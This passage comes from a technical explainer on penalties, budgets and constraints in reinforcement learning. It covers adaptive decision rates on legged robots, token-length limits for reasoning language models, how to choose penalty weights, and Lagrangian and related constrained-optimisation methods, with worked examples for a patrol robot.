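r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵈ⁻¹r_(d−1) − c

where the r terms are the task rewards during the hold and c is a fixed price for running the policy once. The next decision's value is multiplied by γᵈ. If it were multiplied by γ alone, long holds would make time seem to pass more slowly, and the agent could avoid the price of time by holding its actions.

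On a real Go1, with c set to 0.005, the agent could make up to 50 decisions a second. Over three 20-second tests of walking and turning, it ran the policy 365 times per 1,000 steps, 64% less often than a controller that decided at every step, and earned a slightly higher task reward. It made about 17 decisions a second while standing still, increased to 50 when someone pushed it, and dropped back once it was stable.

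A fixed rate of 20 decisions a second would have saved nearly as much, so Sukhija and colleagues also trained a controller at that rate in simulation. The average rewards were similar, but the fixed-rate controller's ranged from 21.5 to 31.7 over five training runs, while the adaptive controller's stayed between 29.7 and 30.6. On the car, which had to spin round and park in reverse, an adaptive agent did no better than a fixed-rate one with the same average rate. Choosing when to decide seems to help mainly when some moments in a task are much harder than others.

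The adaptive controller reduced the total movement of the car's throttle command by 21% compared with the controller that ran 30 times per second. The paper counts this as reduced wear, but the tests were too short to measure energy use, let alone wear.

The penalty c on decisions was hard to set. On the simulated Go1, a penalty of 0.001 or less did not reduce the number of decisions, 0.005 cut it by more than half without hurting task performance, and 0.05 made the reward collapse. On the car, the decision rate barely changed over the whole range of penalties. Sukhija and colleagues therefore also tried setting a budget for the share of steps at which the agent makes a decision, with a multiplier that adjusts the penalty during training. The Go1 then stayed within 5% of its budget on average. With budgets of 60% or more, it did as well as the controller that decided at every step. It did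 worse with budgets of 30% or 40%, although the agent with the fixed penalty had matched that controller while deciding at about 40% of steps.

Holding an action also means ignoring the sensors. If someone pushes the robot just after it starts a ten-step hold, it can't respond for a fifth of a second. The designer can limit this delay by setting a maximum hold length.

Making fewer decisions matters more when each one takes a lot of computation. In simulation, Sukhija and colleagues applied their method to a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The network plans up to 50 movements at once, and the agent learned how many to carry out before running it again. The agent ran the network 38% less often than a schedule of once every 20 steps and succeeded as often, although each test had only ten attempts.

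### Language models with a length limit

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word, so the number of tokens roughly indicates how long the user waits. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, sometimes for tens of thousands of tokens, and like robots they can trade time against success.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a small model to follow a length given in the prompt. They added an instruction to think for n tokens to each maths problem, with n chosen at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

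1 if the answer is correct, minus 0.0003 × |n − tokens used|

so missing the target by 1,000 tokens cost 0.3. On maths problems the average length was within about 3% of the target, though single answers varied more (the typical error was 18%). On general knowledge questions, the average error was about 40%.

This reward penalises a model for finishing early, even on an easy problem. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained a second version that treats n as a maximum. A correct answer earns 0.5 if it uses exactly n tokens, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Averaged over four sets of maths problems, this version got 46.2% right with 720 tokens and 48.5% with 866. A model of the same size that didn't use long reasoning got 41.0% with 752. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a company's model with both rewards, on limits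 from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

A simpler option is to penalize every token and set no target. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tried this on a model with a billion parameters, subtracting 0.005 per token from a reward of 1 for a correct answer. On school word problems, the average answer shrank from 78 tokens to 29, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward the model was trained on still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because shorter answers reduced the penalty by more than the drop in accuracy reduced the reward for correct answers.

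*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) reports a worse failure, in which a length penalty drove accuracy to zero even when the reward for a correct answer was five times the largest possible penalty. With those weights, full-length answers would still have scored better than empty ones if more than a fifth of them were correct, so a badly chosen penalty weight may not fully explain the failure. In the paper's alternative, the model answers several problems within one fixed token limit. The follow-up paper, *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), explains that a penalty lowers the score for every token, including useful ones, while under a shared limit a token reduces the score only if it leaves too little room for another answer.

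Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set a budget B for the average length and let training adjust the weight of the penalty to meet it. They charged an answer of L tokens

max((L − B)/B, 0)

so an answer within the budget cost nothing. When they charged (L − B)/B without the floor at zero, the model gained by going further and further below the budget, and early in training its answers collapsed into very short nonsense. The table gives their results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over four sets of maths problems.

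| Further training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| Correctness only | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Fixed length penalty | 47.2% | 3,277 |
| L1, maximum length | 45.4% | 2,231 |
| Hard limit, tightened in stages | 49.7% | 2,819 |
| Average budget of 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| Average budget of 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |

With a budget of 1,000, the model was about as accurate as with the fixed penalty and used half as many tokens. This result favours budgets, but the table includes only one weight for the fixed penalty, and another might have done better. The model also didn't keep exactly to its budgets on the test problems, some of which were harder than average.

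Reasoning can sometimes be shortened without losing accuracy. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained models with several kinds of length penalty at different strengths and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, one model scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens and 19.5% with over 12,000. As reasoning grew longer, the models' most common answer was right on more problems, but individual attempts also differed from it more often.

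The best reasoning length varies from problem to problem, so each problem could have its own limit. *The Halt Vector* (2026) found less benefit from this than expected. In stored answers, a single limit gave no useful training signal for about half of the problems, and individual limits reduced that to 1%. But in actual training, the best version with individual limits shortened the reasoning by only 4.5%, compared with 5.9% for a plain penalty, though it was more accurate (83.0% against 80.3%).

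The crudest limit is a cap during training, where an answer that isn't finished in time earns no reward. Developers often set one just to save computing costs. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3.5-4B on maths with a cap of 8,000 tokens, then tested it on AIME problems with different limits.

| Limit in the test | Before training | After training |
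|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 tokens | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 tokens | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 tokens | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 tokens | 78.8% | 56.5% |

Training with a token cap raised scores substantially at limits near the cap but lowered them substantially at limits far above it. The model trained with a 4,000-token cap used about 5,000 tokens on average even when it was allowed 64,000, and making it continue did not raise its score on these problems. The harm was much smaller on science and programming questions, where the model trained with an 8,000-token cap lost only one or two percentage points at the highest limit and used less than half as many tokens.

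The cap resembles a deadline that is missing from the state. The prompt did not mention it, so the model could not learn to behave differently under short and long limits. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026), the prompt gave the agents their total and remaining budget at every turn. The budget limited tokens, turns or calls to other programs while the agents carried out multi-turn tasks in simulated phone apps and a simple grid world. Rewards were not discounted, so all the pressure to finish came from the budget.

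Information alone was not enough, as the larger of the two models finished only 37% of the app tasks within a budget of 36 turns before the extra training. Training with a reward that depended on the budget raised success and made the agents adapt to new budgets. With only ten turns, for example, they made nearly two calls per turn, while agents trained on task success alone made about one.

Lamb and colleagues then compared ten such rewards by their average shortfall from the best one at each budget. Cutting the agent off at the limit during training gave a shortfall of 7.6 percentage points. Letting it finish but giving no reward if it went over gave only 3.3, probably because training could then discourage the wasteful actions beyond the limit. Penalizing every unit used, starting with the first, gave 3.8. The smallest shortfall, 2.9 points, came from combining a learned penalty for going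 over with another based on the size of the overrun. A reward of −1 for any overrun generally kept agents within budget most reliably, but its shortfall was 6.0 points, possibly because the agents became too cautious near the limit.

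## How does a penalty work, and what happens when its weight is wrong?

With a penalty, the reward at each step depends on a fixed weight w:

reward = task reward − w × cost

The weight acts as an exchange rate between the task reward and the penalty. If the reward is measured in metres and the penalty in joules, a weight of 0.0125 makes using another joule worthwhile only if the agent gains at least 1.25 centimetres. If there are several penalties, each has its own weight.

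Penalties are the default in most of deep learning, and Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give three reasons. A penalty leaves a single objective, so ordinary training code works unchanged. It assumes little about the problem's mathematical structure. And it adds little time to each training step. A penalty also avoids the problem of setting a limit that no policy can meet. The patrol robot draws 20 watts at a standstill, so no policy could keep it under 15 watts, but for any penalty weight there is still a best policy.

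### The patrol robot under a penalty

With a penalty on power, the patrol robot earns

v − w(20 + 40v²)

per second. Going slightly faster adds reward at a rate of 1 and adds penalty at a rate of 80wv. The best speed is where the two are equal, which is 1/(80w), or the top speed of 2 metres per second if that is lower.

| Weight | Best speed | Power | Reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2 m/s | 180 W | 1.1 |
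| 0.0125 | 1 m/s | 60 W | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 m/s | 22.5 W | −0.875 |

A weight of 0.0125 meets the owner's limit exactly, but nobody could tell that from the number. The weight comes from solving an equation that includes the robot's power formula, and a walking robot has no equation that simple. Changing the weight also affects the robot unevenly: below 0.00625 the penalty doesn't slow it at all, and above that, doubling the weight cuts the power used for movement by three quarters.

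The right weight also depends on the machine. If a bigger computer raises the idle draw from 20 to 40 watts and the weight stays at 0.0125, the robot still drives at 1 metre per second but draws 80 watts. If instead a heavy load doubles the power needed for movement, the robot with the same weight drives at 0.5 metres per second and draws 40 watts, although it could drive at 0.71 metres per second within the limit.

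### A case where one weight was enough

Fu and colleagues got good results at three different speeds with a short reward and the same energy weight. Their reward for the A1 robot subtracted 20 times the gap between the robot's speed and a target speed, subtracted 0.04 times the mechanical power, and added a bonus for not falling, equal to 20 times the target speed. Two smaller terms discouraged drifting sideways and turning. A robot that stood still lost as much for missing its target speed as it gained from the bonus, so it could earn a positive reward only by moving.

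Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each target speed. The robot learned to walk at 0.375 metres per second, trot at 0.9 and bounce at 1.5, with no gait programmed in advance, and the real A1 put its feet down in the same order as the simulated one. Without the energy term, the robot learned to tap its feet rapidly, which the researchers considered unusable on real hardware because it could burn out the motors. Compared with a conventional controller that followed preset gaits and was not designed to save energy, the learned policies used 65% less mechanical energy per metre when walking, 47% less when trotting and 3% less when bouncing.

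One weight probably sufficed because the robot had little to gain by slowing down, given the rest of the reward. Based on the reported energy use, the penalty was roughly 6% of the largest possible reward for the walk, 9% for the trot and 17% for the bounce. This was large enough to determine how the robot moved at a given speed, but too small to make missing the target speed worthwhile.

The method was less reliable outside this setup. When Fu and colleagues trained a single policy on all speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, and it wasted energy by trotting at high speed. They first had to train it to imitate the three separate policies. Training on flat ground, without small bumps, produced unstable gaits in all ten attempts.

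### Too low, too high

Peri and colleagues trained a simulated dog to run and found that torque-penalty weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 gave similar task returns, but at 0.1 the dog crawled. A weight of 0.1 worked well when the same dog only had to walk, and 0.01 and 0.1 were equally good for a humanoid learning to sit. A weight that works for an easy task can therefore be too high for a more energetic task on the same body.

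On the real Go2, a policy trained with no torque penalty made large jumps and failed to finish a walk of under four metres. Peri and colleagues then tuned the weight by hand to 0.0002. Using that one weight for both standing and walking, the new policy drew 41% less current than the factory controller when standing. It drew 9% more when walking, but that difference was smaller than the variation in its current.

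The damage from a high weight can also come suddenly. Li, Bhimwal and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, trained a two-wheeled robot that uses propellers to help it climb steps. They further trained one policy that could already climb, using energy weights of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. In simulation, the share of attempts that cleared a 6-centimetre step fell from 52.6% with no penalty to 39.8% at a weight of 4. It was about the same at 6, then dropped to 11.8% at 8.

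Energy use fell steadily over the same range, from 740 to 505 joules in attempts that climbed one step. Li and colleagues compared only attempts with the same number of steps climbed, because a robot that gives up also saves energy. Their chosen weight of 4 reduced energy use by 11% and the success rate by about 13 percentage points. They trained each version only once, so the exact weight at which success drops is uncertain.

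For some robots, a usable weight is hard to find. Huang and colleagues tried nine energy weights between 0.001 and 0.1 on their small humanoid. They found that the low weights saved no energy and the high ones made the robot fall.

Weights also transfer badly between machines. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) uses the same squared-torque formula for several Unitree robots, but sets the weight at 0.0002 for the small four-legged models and at 0.00000015, over a thousand times lower, for the knees and ankles of the G1 humanoid. This is probably partly because a humanoid's legs need larger torques, which the formula squares.

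### Common remedies

One remedy is normalisation, dividing each quantity by a typical value so that the weights no longer depend on units or the robot's size. For the patrol robot, a designer might divide power by 60 watts and speed by 1 metre per second. The correct weight is then 0.75, which is easier to find by trial than 0.0125 but still not obvious. The natural first guess of 1 would give 0.75 metres per second and 42.5 watts, well under the limit.

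Normalisation can make one set of weights work for many machines. *Shape Your Body* (2026) trained policies for 50 simulated robots, from small quadrupeds to full-size humanoids, with the same 19 penalties and weights. It averages the joint penalties over the number of joints, so a robot with 30 motors is not penalised more than one with 12 just for having more motors.

A second remedy is to start with a low weight and raise it during training. An untrained robot falls over whenever it tries to walk, so at first it receives the penalties for moving but not the reward for walking. Standing still then looks like the best option, and the robot may never learn that walking would earn more reward. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports this problem and fixes it by multiplying all the penalties by a factor that rises from 0 to 1.

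An earlier paper, *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), used the same idea to train the four-legged robot ANYmal. The factor starts at 0.3, and each round of training raises it to the power 0.997, so it reaches about 0.76 after 500 rounds and 0.94 after 1,000. The robot learns to move first and to move economically later. Such a schedule is not always necessary, since Fu and colleagues' A1 robot first learned to stand still and then started walking without one.

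*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) notes that raising penalty weights gradually makes training less sensitive to their exact values. But the final weight still determines the trade-off. If the patrol robot's penalty weight rises slowly to 0.05, the robot still ends up moving at 0.25 metres per second. Li and colleagues added the energy penalty only after the climbing robot had learned to climb, and the robot still cleared fewer steps as a result.

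A large penalty, like a large step cost, can make ending the episode early the highest-scoring option, as it would for the patrol robot at a weight of 0.05. *Shape Your Body* prevents this by replacing any negative total with zero and adding a small bonus for staying upright. However, replacing negative totals with zero can also remove the differences between options. At a weight of 0.05, the patrol robot would score exactly zero at every speed, so the scores would give it no basis for choosing one.

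Designers can also clip the task reward at a target, so that exceeding it earns nothing extra. If the patrol robot's task reward stops rising at 1 metre per second, any positive weight up to 0.0125 makes the robot travel at exactly that speed. The designer no longer has to find a single correct weight, but does have to know the right speed in advance.

This works less well when speed fluctuates. Suppose the robot spends half its time 0.2 metres per second above its average speed and half 0.2 below. It loses reward when it is slow but gets no extra reward when it is fast. Weights of 0.0125, 0.00625 and 0.005 now give average speeds of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 metres per second, so the choice of weight matters again. Bohez and colleagues saw this in a simulated four-legged robot, which usually exceeded its target speed unless the weight was high.

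### The cost of finding the weight

Each guess at a weight takes a full training run to check. Ramirez and colleagues wanted to make a neural network smaller by requiring at least half of its parameters to be zero. They first trained it with one weight that was too high and one that was too low, then repeatedly tried a value in between. They needed seven runs to get within one percentage point of the target. The same search on the patrol robot, starting from weights of 0.005 and 0.05, takes eight runs to find a weight at which the robot draws between 58 and 60 watts.

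In a second example, Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages of 54% or less, and the other six gave 75% or more. Of the weights that met the requirement, the one with the average closest to 70% gave 74% accuracy, while a method that adjusted the weight during training reached the 70% target with 84% accuracy. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight. In some problems, no such weight exists.

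Having several penalties makes the search much harder, because changing one weight can alter the best value of another. Trying every combination of just two weights for each of the 19 penalties in *Shape Your Body* would take 524,288 runs. In practice, people adjust a few weights at a time and watch the robot. For ANYmal, this took about two days for walking, as estimated in the 2019 paper, and about a week for getting up after a fall, partly because safety concerns were hard to express as penalties.

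Designers can now automate the tuning of these weights. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent tuned the rewards of a four-legged robot over dozens of experiments. Stronger stability penalties improved speed tracking up to a weight of 10 but were destructive at 12. When the agent raised the weights on the speed-tracking rewards, the total reward rose to 174.1, but the speed error was 0.282, worse than the 0.271 of an earlier run. Totals calculated with different weights are not comparable, so a human or AI tuning the weights has to measure speed and energy separately.

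### Requirements and preferences

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalties weaken accountability. Anyone can check whether a robot stays within a 60-watt limit, and raising the limit to 80 is a visible decision. With a penalty, an engineer might lower the patrol robot's weight from 0.0125 to 0.01 so that it covers more ground. The change looks like routine tuning, but it raises power to 82.5 watts, and it breaks no rule if the limit isn't written down.

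This argument is weaker when the owner keeps a written limit and tests the finished robot against it. Ramirez and colleagues accept that the level a penalty produces can be measured. The test would reveal the 82.5 watts however the engineer had trained the policy. But the training objective still wouldn't include the limit, so after a failed test the engineer would have to guess another weight and train again.

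They limit their case to non-negotiable requirements. A penalty may be the better choice for a soft preference, or for a proxy with no clear threshold, and moderate tuning often gives acceptable results. Many wear measures are proxies of this kind. Nobody knows how much a motor command may change per step before it damages a gearbox, so a strict limit would be arbitrary, while a modest penalty favours the smoother of two equally good motions. The patrol robot's 60-watt limit is different because its owner has chosen a number and can measure whether the robot meets it.

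## How does a constraint hold an agent to a limit?

A constraint puts the patrol robot's 60-watt limit directly into the training problem, and the training algorithm calculates how strongly to discourage power use.

### The constrained decision process

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from each state to any other after each action, a reward function R, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds one or more cost functions C₁, C₂ and so on, each with a limit d₁, d₂ and so on. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π, and J_C(π) for the same discounted sum with a cost in place of the reward. The problem is then to

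maximise J(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d for every cost

For the patrol robot, the reward is its speed, the only cost is its power draw, and the owner's 60-watt cap sets the limit. A policy that meets every limit is called feasible.

Because J_C is a discounted sum, *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) converts a limit on an average by dividing it by 1 − γ. If the patrol robot makes one decision a second and γ is 0.99, a limit of 60 watts becomes a discounted total of 6,000. The two limits are not equivalent. Later power use counts for so little in the discounted total that a robot could stand still for 138 seconds, then drive at top speed forever, and still stay under 6,000. The constraint would allow this policy, although the agent wouldn't choose it here because it earns less discounted reward than steady driving. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler,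 Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) avoids the problem by checking the plain average against the limit and using the discounted cost only to guide the policy.

### Limits on averages and limits on every step

Suppose the patrol robot spends half its time on a ramp, where movement takes twice as much power. If its average power is limited to 60 watts, its best speeds are 1.15 metres per second on the flat, where it draws 73 watts, and 0.58 on the ramp, where it draws 47. If its power is limited to 60 watts at every moment, it drives at 1 metre per second on the flat and 0.71 on the ramp, and is only about 1.4% slower overall. A limit on the average is enough to make a battery last through a shift, but if a fuse blows above 60 watts, the robot needs the limit at every moment.

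An expected cost is also an average over episodes. A robot that draws 50 watts on nine missions and 150 on the tenth has an expected draw of 60 watts, but its battery may run out on the tenth. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui distinguish seven kinds of constraint, from a limit on the expected total cost to a limit that must hold at every step with probability 1. About half the work in their table, including most of the algorithms roboticists use, addresses only the expected total.

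Kim and colleagues use a constraint between an average limit and a strict one. They define a variable that is 1 whenever a joint is outside its permitted range and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of time the joint spends outside. They cap most of these shares at 2.5%. A cap of zero is hard to meet because the policy chooses its actions partly at random during training.

### A cap on cost or a floor under the task

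A designer can also constrain task performance and minimise energy, time or wear, as Bohez and colleagues did with their floor of 0.9. For the patrol robot, "go as fast as possible on 60 watts" and "use as little power as possible at 1 metre per second" lead to the same policy until conditions change. If a heavy load doubles the power needed for movement, the robot with the power cap slows to 0.71 metres per second and still draws 60 watts, while the robot with the speed floor keeps its speed and draws 100 watts.

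The two constraints also differ at the start of training, when a robot can often meet a power cap by barely moving but almost never meets a task floor. Bohez and colleagues point out that the task floor therefore rules out any algorithm that must start from a feasible policy.

### How training finds the weight

The usual method combines the reward and the constraint in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

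L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier, λ, is never negative. If a fixed policy exceeds the limit, L falls without bound as λ grows. If the policy keeps within the limit, L is smallest when λ is 0, where it equals J(π). The policy with the highest minimum of L over λ is therefore the best feasible policy.

In practice, training alternates between two steps. With λ held fixed, the agent learns as if λ were an ordinary penalty weight. Then the algorithm changes λ in the direction that lowers L. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a small step downhill gives

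λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is the step size. While the cost is over the limit, λ rises in proportion to the excess, and while there is room to spare, λ falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the multiplier a "learned price of constraint violation".

For the patrol robot, J_C is the average power and d is 60. As with a fixed weight, the best speed is 1/(80λ), up to the top speed. The table starts from a multiplier of 0 and assumes the robot finds its best speed in every round.

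| Round | λ (step size 0.0001) | Power | λ (step size 0.001) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 180 W | 0 | 180 W |
| 2 | 0.0120 | 63.4 W | 0.1200 | 20.4 W |
| 3 | 0.0123 | 61.0 W | 0.0804 | 21.0 W |
| 4 | 0.0124 | 60.4 W | 0.0414 | 23.6 W |
| 5 | 0.0125 | 60.1 W | 0.0050 | 180 W |

With the smaller step size, the multiplier settles at 0.0125, the weight that solves the equation in the previous section. The larger step size makes the multiplier overshoot this value, and the robot nearly stops. The multiplier then takes three rounds to come down, and it falls too far.

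A constraint still requires someone to choose a step size, but that choice needs much less precision than choosing a fixed weight. Only one fixed weight gives the patrol robot exactly 60 watts, while any step size below about 0.0003 gets there eventually. The multiplier also adapts when the machine changes. If a bigger computer raises the idle draw to 40 watts, the multiplier rises to 0.0177 and the robot slows down until it is back at 60 watts. A fixed weight would not bring it back to the limit. If no policy could meet the limit, the multiplier would keep rising for as long as training continued.

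Tessler and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this kind of training converges to a policy that stays within the limit. The multiplier must change much more slowly than the policy, and some small change must be able to improve any policy that exceeds the limit. They tested the method on six simulated robots by limiting average torque to 25%, aiming to make the motors last longer. The table gives average torque and then task reward.

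| Simulated robot | No penalty | Fixed weight of 0.1 | Learned multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% / 94 | 32.8% / 17 | 24.0% / 73 |
| Walker | 24.6% / 3,364 | 13.6% / 824 | 25.2% / 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5% / 2,611 | 15.7% / 866 | 26.0% / 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6% / 617 | 28.5% / 1,152 | 24.3% / 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8% / 2,990 | 13.9% / −0.4 | 26.7% / 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7% / 1,313 | 16.6% / 1,012 | 15.2% / 1,032 |

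The multiplier brought five of the robots close to the limit, though three of them ended slightly over it. The fixed weight of 0.1 was too low for the swimmer and so high for the half-cheetah that it stopped earning reward. Without a penalty, the walker already met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward as it did with the multiplier. Its multiplier may have risen early in training, when torque was still high, and pushed the policy into a poor gait that later training didn't correct. Tessler and colleagues tried only three nonzero fixed weights, many orders of magnitude apart, so the experiment doesn't show how well a carefully tuned weight would have done.

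### Why the multiplier oscillates

A real agent doesn't reach its best policy before the multiplier changes again. Suppose the patrol robot starts at a standstill and, in each round, moves its speed only a tenth of the way towards the best speed for the current multiplier. With the step size of 0.0001 that worked well before, its power climbs to 95 watts, drops to 46 and climbs again to 68. The multiplier keeps rising while power is above the 60-watt limit, even when the robot is slowing down. By the time power is back at the limit, the multiplier is nearly twice what it should be.

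Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem from control engineering. The standard update is integral control, which responds to the sum of all past errors and is known for overshooting. They added two terms from the controllers used in ordinary machinery:

λ = K_I × (sum of past excesses) + K_P × (current excess) + K_D × (latest rise in cost)

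with negative values replaced by zero. The second term (proportional control) responds at once and disappears as soon as the cost is back at the limit. The third (derivative control) can raise the multiplier before the cost reaches the limit, if the cost is climbing fast.

The table shows what the proportional term does for the slow-learning patrol robot.

| Update | First peak | Next low | Second peak |
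|---|---|---|---|
| K_I = 0.0001 | 95 W | 46 W | 68 W |
| K_I = 0.001 | 72 W | 52 W | 68 W |
| K_I = 0.0001, K_P = 0.001 | 72 W | none | none |

In the last row, power falls steadily from its peak towards the 60-watt limit. Without the integral term, it would settle at about 71 watts, because the proportional term is zero at the limit and the robot needs a multiplier of 0.0125 to stay there.

In the second row, a larger step size made the swings smaller, the opposite of what happened when the robot relearned its best speed every round. Stooke and colleagues found the same effect in simulated robots that had to reach goals without touching hazards. Larger step sizes shrank the oscillations and eventually removed them, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. With proportional control, reward stayed high over a wide range of step sizes and violations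 were much less severe. The limit in these experiments was on collisions rather than energy, but the mechanism does not depend on which quantity is limited.

The right step size also depends on units. If the patrol robot's reward were in centimetres instead of metres, the correct multiplier would be 1.25, and a step size of 0.0001 would take far longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost so that reward and cost affect the policy equally strongly when λ is 1. With this correction, learning was almost the same when they multiplied or divided the rewards by ten.

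Bohez and colleagues reduced the oscillation in another way, by giving each state its own multiplier. A single multiplier may not be enough. To draw exactly 60 watts everywhere, for example, the patrol robot needs a multiplier of 0.0125 on the flat and 0.0088 on the ramp. No one could list a value for every situation a walking robot might meet, so a neural network learns to output the multiplier, λ, from the state. The floor then applies to the expected future return from each state, not just to the average over all states.

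In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to average at least 0.5 metres per second on as little power as possible. With a single multiplier, the robot swung between walking too slowly and using too much power, and took a long time to settle. With state-dependent multipliers, it stayed closer to the target and used slightly less power. For target speeds from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second, its average speed was never more than 0.05 metres per second above the target. But a floor for every state can be impossible to meet. A pendulum still hanging down can't yet earn the reward for being upright, so the designer may have to set a lower floor for such states.

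The same method worked on a real robot arm, which had to move a cube to a target while keeping it visible to a camera at least 95% of the time. For the first 200 training steps, nearly all the weight was on visibility. Once the arm met that requirement, the weight shifted, ending at about 80% on reaching the target and 20% on visibility.

### Other responses to a violation

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the algorithm behind many learned walking controllers. It estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state, and makes actions with a high advantage more likely. PPO-Lagrangian replaces this with

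reward advantage − λ × cost advantage

and updates λ as above. The change takes little code, which helps explain why it is a common baseline. But nothing in it keeps the policy within the limit during training. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced an algorithm of the same name, a multiplier method usually ended within the limits but broke them along the way. The new algorithm instead worked out each update so that the estimated cost stayed within the limit, and on the simpler tasks it followed the limit almost exactly. Kim and colleagues found that its computing time grew in proportion to the number of constraints, which makes it awkward for a robot with a dozen of them.

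*CRPO* (2020) uses no multiplier. When a cost is over its limit, the next update only reduces that cost. Otherwise, the update only increases the reward. If the patrol robot changed its speed by 0.05 metres per second at a time, it would speed up to 1.05, exceed the power limit by drawing 64 watts, slow down to 1 and repeat. The method is simple and has a proof of convergence, but correcting constraints one at a time can be inefficient when there are many.

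*IPO* (2019), short for interior-point policy optimization, adds a barrier inside the limit. The agent maximises

J(π) + log(d − J_C(π)) / t

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, so the policy always stays some distance below it. The designer sets that distance through a constant, t. The patrol robot would draw 53 watts with t at 10 and 59 watts with t at 100. The drawback of a large t, as *CSPO* (2026) notes, is that the slope near the limit becomes very steep.

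Since a negative number has no logarithm, the barrier doesn't work for a policy that is already over the limit, as most untrained policies are. Kim and colleagues solve this by temporarily raising the limit to just above the policy's current level. If the patrol robot were drawing 180 watts, they would set its limit to 181.2 watts. As the barrier pushed the power down, they would lower the limit with it until the limit was back at 60 watts.

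P3O, the method of *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), penalises only the excess:

J(π) − κ × max(0, J_C(π) − d)

For the patrol robot, any κ of 0.0125 or more gives exactly 1 metre per second and 60 watts. Below that, the limit doesn't hold. An ordinary penalty with a large weight slows the robot almost to a stop because it also penalizes the first 60 watts. With P3O, the designer only has to make the weight large enough, but there is no safety margin. When Kim and colleagues trained the same robot with P3O and with their modified version of IPO, the P3O policy ended right at several limits and sometimes broke them. The modified IPO policy stayed well within all the limits and earned slightly more reward.

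### Constraints as terminations

Many robot simulations end an episode when the robot falls over, which takes away all the reward it could still have earned. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for constraints as terminations, turned this into a general method. Each violation removes a fraction δ of the current reward and all later reward, where

δ = p × (size of the violation) / (largest recent violation)

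and p is the largest fraction that the constraint can remove. If the robot breaks several constraints at once, only the largest δ counts. The simulated robot carries on walking, so it can still learn how to get back within its limits.

For example, the small four-legged robot Solo-12 should not exert more than 3 newton metres at any joint. If it exerts 4 newton metres, and the largest recent violation exceeded the limit by 4, then with p at 0.25 it loses about 6% of its future reward. Losses from repeated small violations compound, so with γ at 0.99, a robot that loses 5% at every step keeps only about a sixth of its return. The method requires rewards that are never negative, because otherwise the robot could gain by breaking the limit to cut off negative rewards.

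Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12 in simulation with more than 60 constraint terms, covering torques, joint speeds, impacts and walking style. The results depended decisively on how abruptly the method enforced these constraints. The table gives averages over four training runs.

| Method | Reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation removes all future reward | 0 | – |
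| p = 1 for every constraint | 0 | – |
| P3O, adapted for legged robots | 593 | 8% |
| CaT with p rising gradually | 683 | 0.5% |

An untrained robot is always breaking some constraint, so if any violation takes away all reward, the robot has nothing to learn from. In the version that worked, p rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for most constraints. It was 1 from the start only for body or knee collisions and hard footfalls. The P3O result comes from the team's own reproduction, which learned only after they turned two of its constraints back into rewards.

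The policies then had to make the real robot climb stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. They succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. When the reward for following the commanded speed was replaced with another constraint, success rose to 91%, but the robot exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time.

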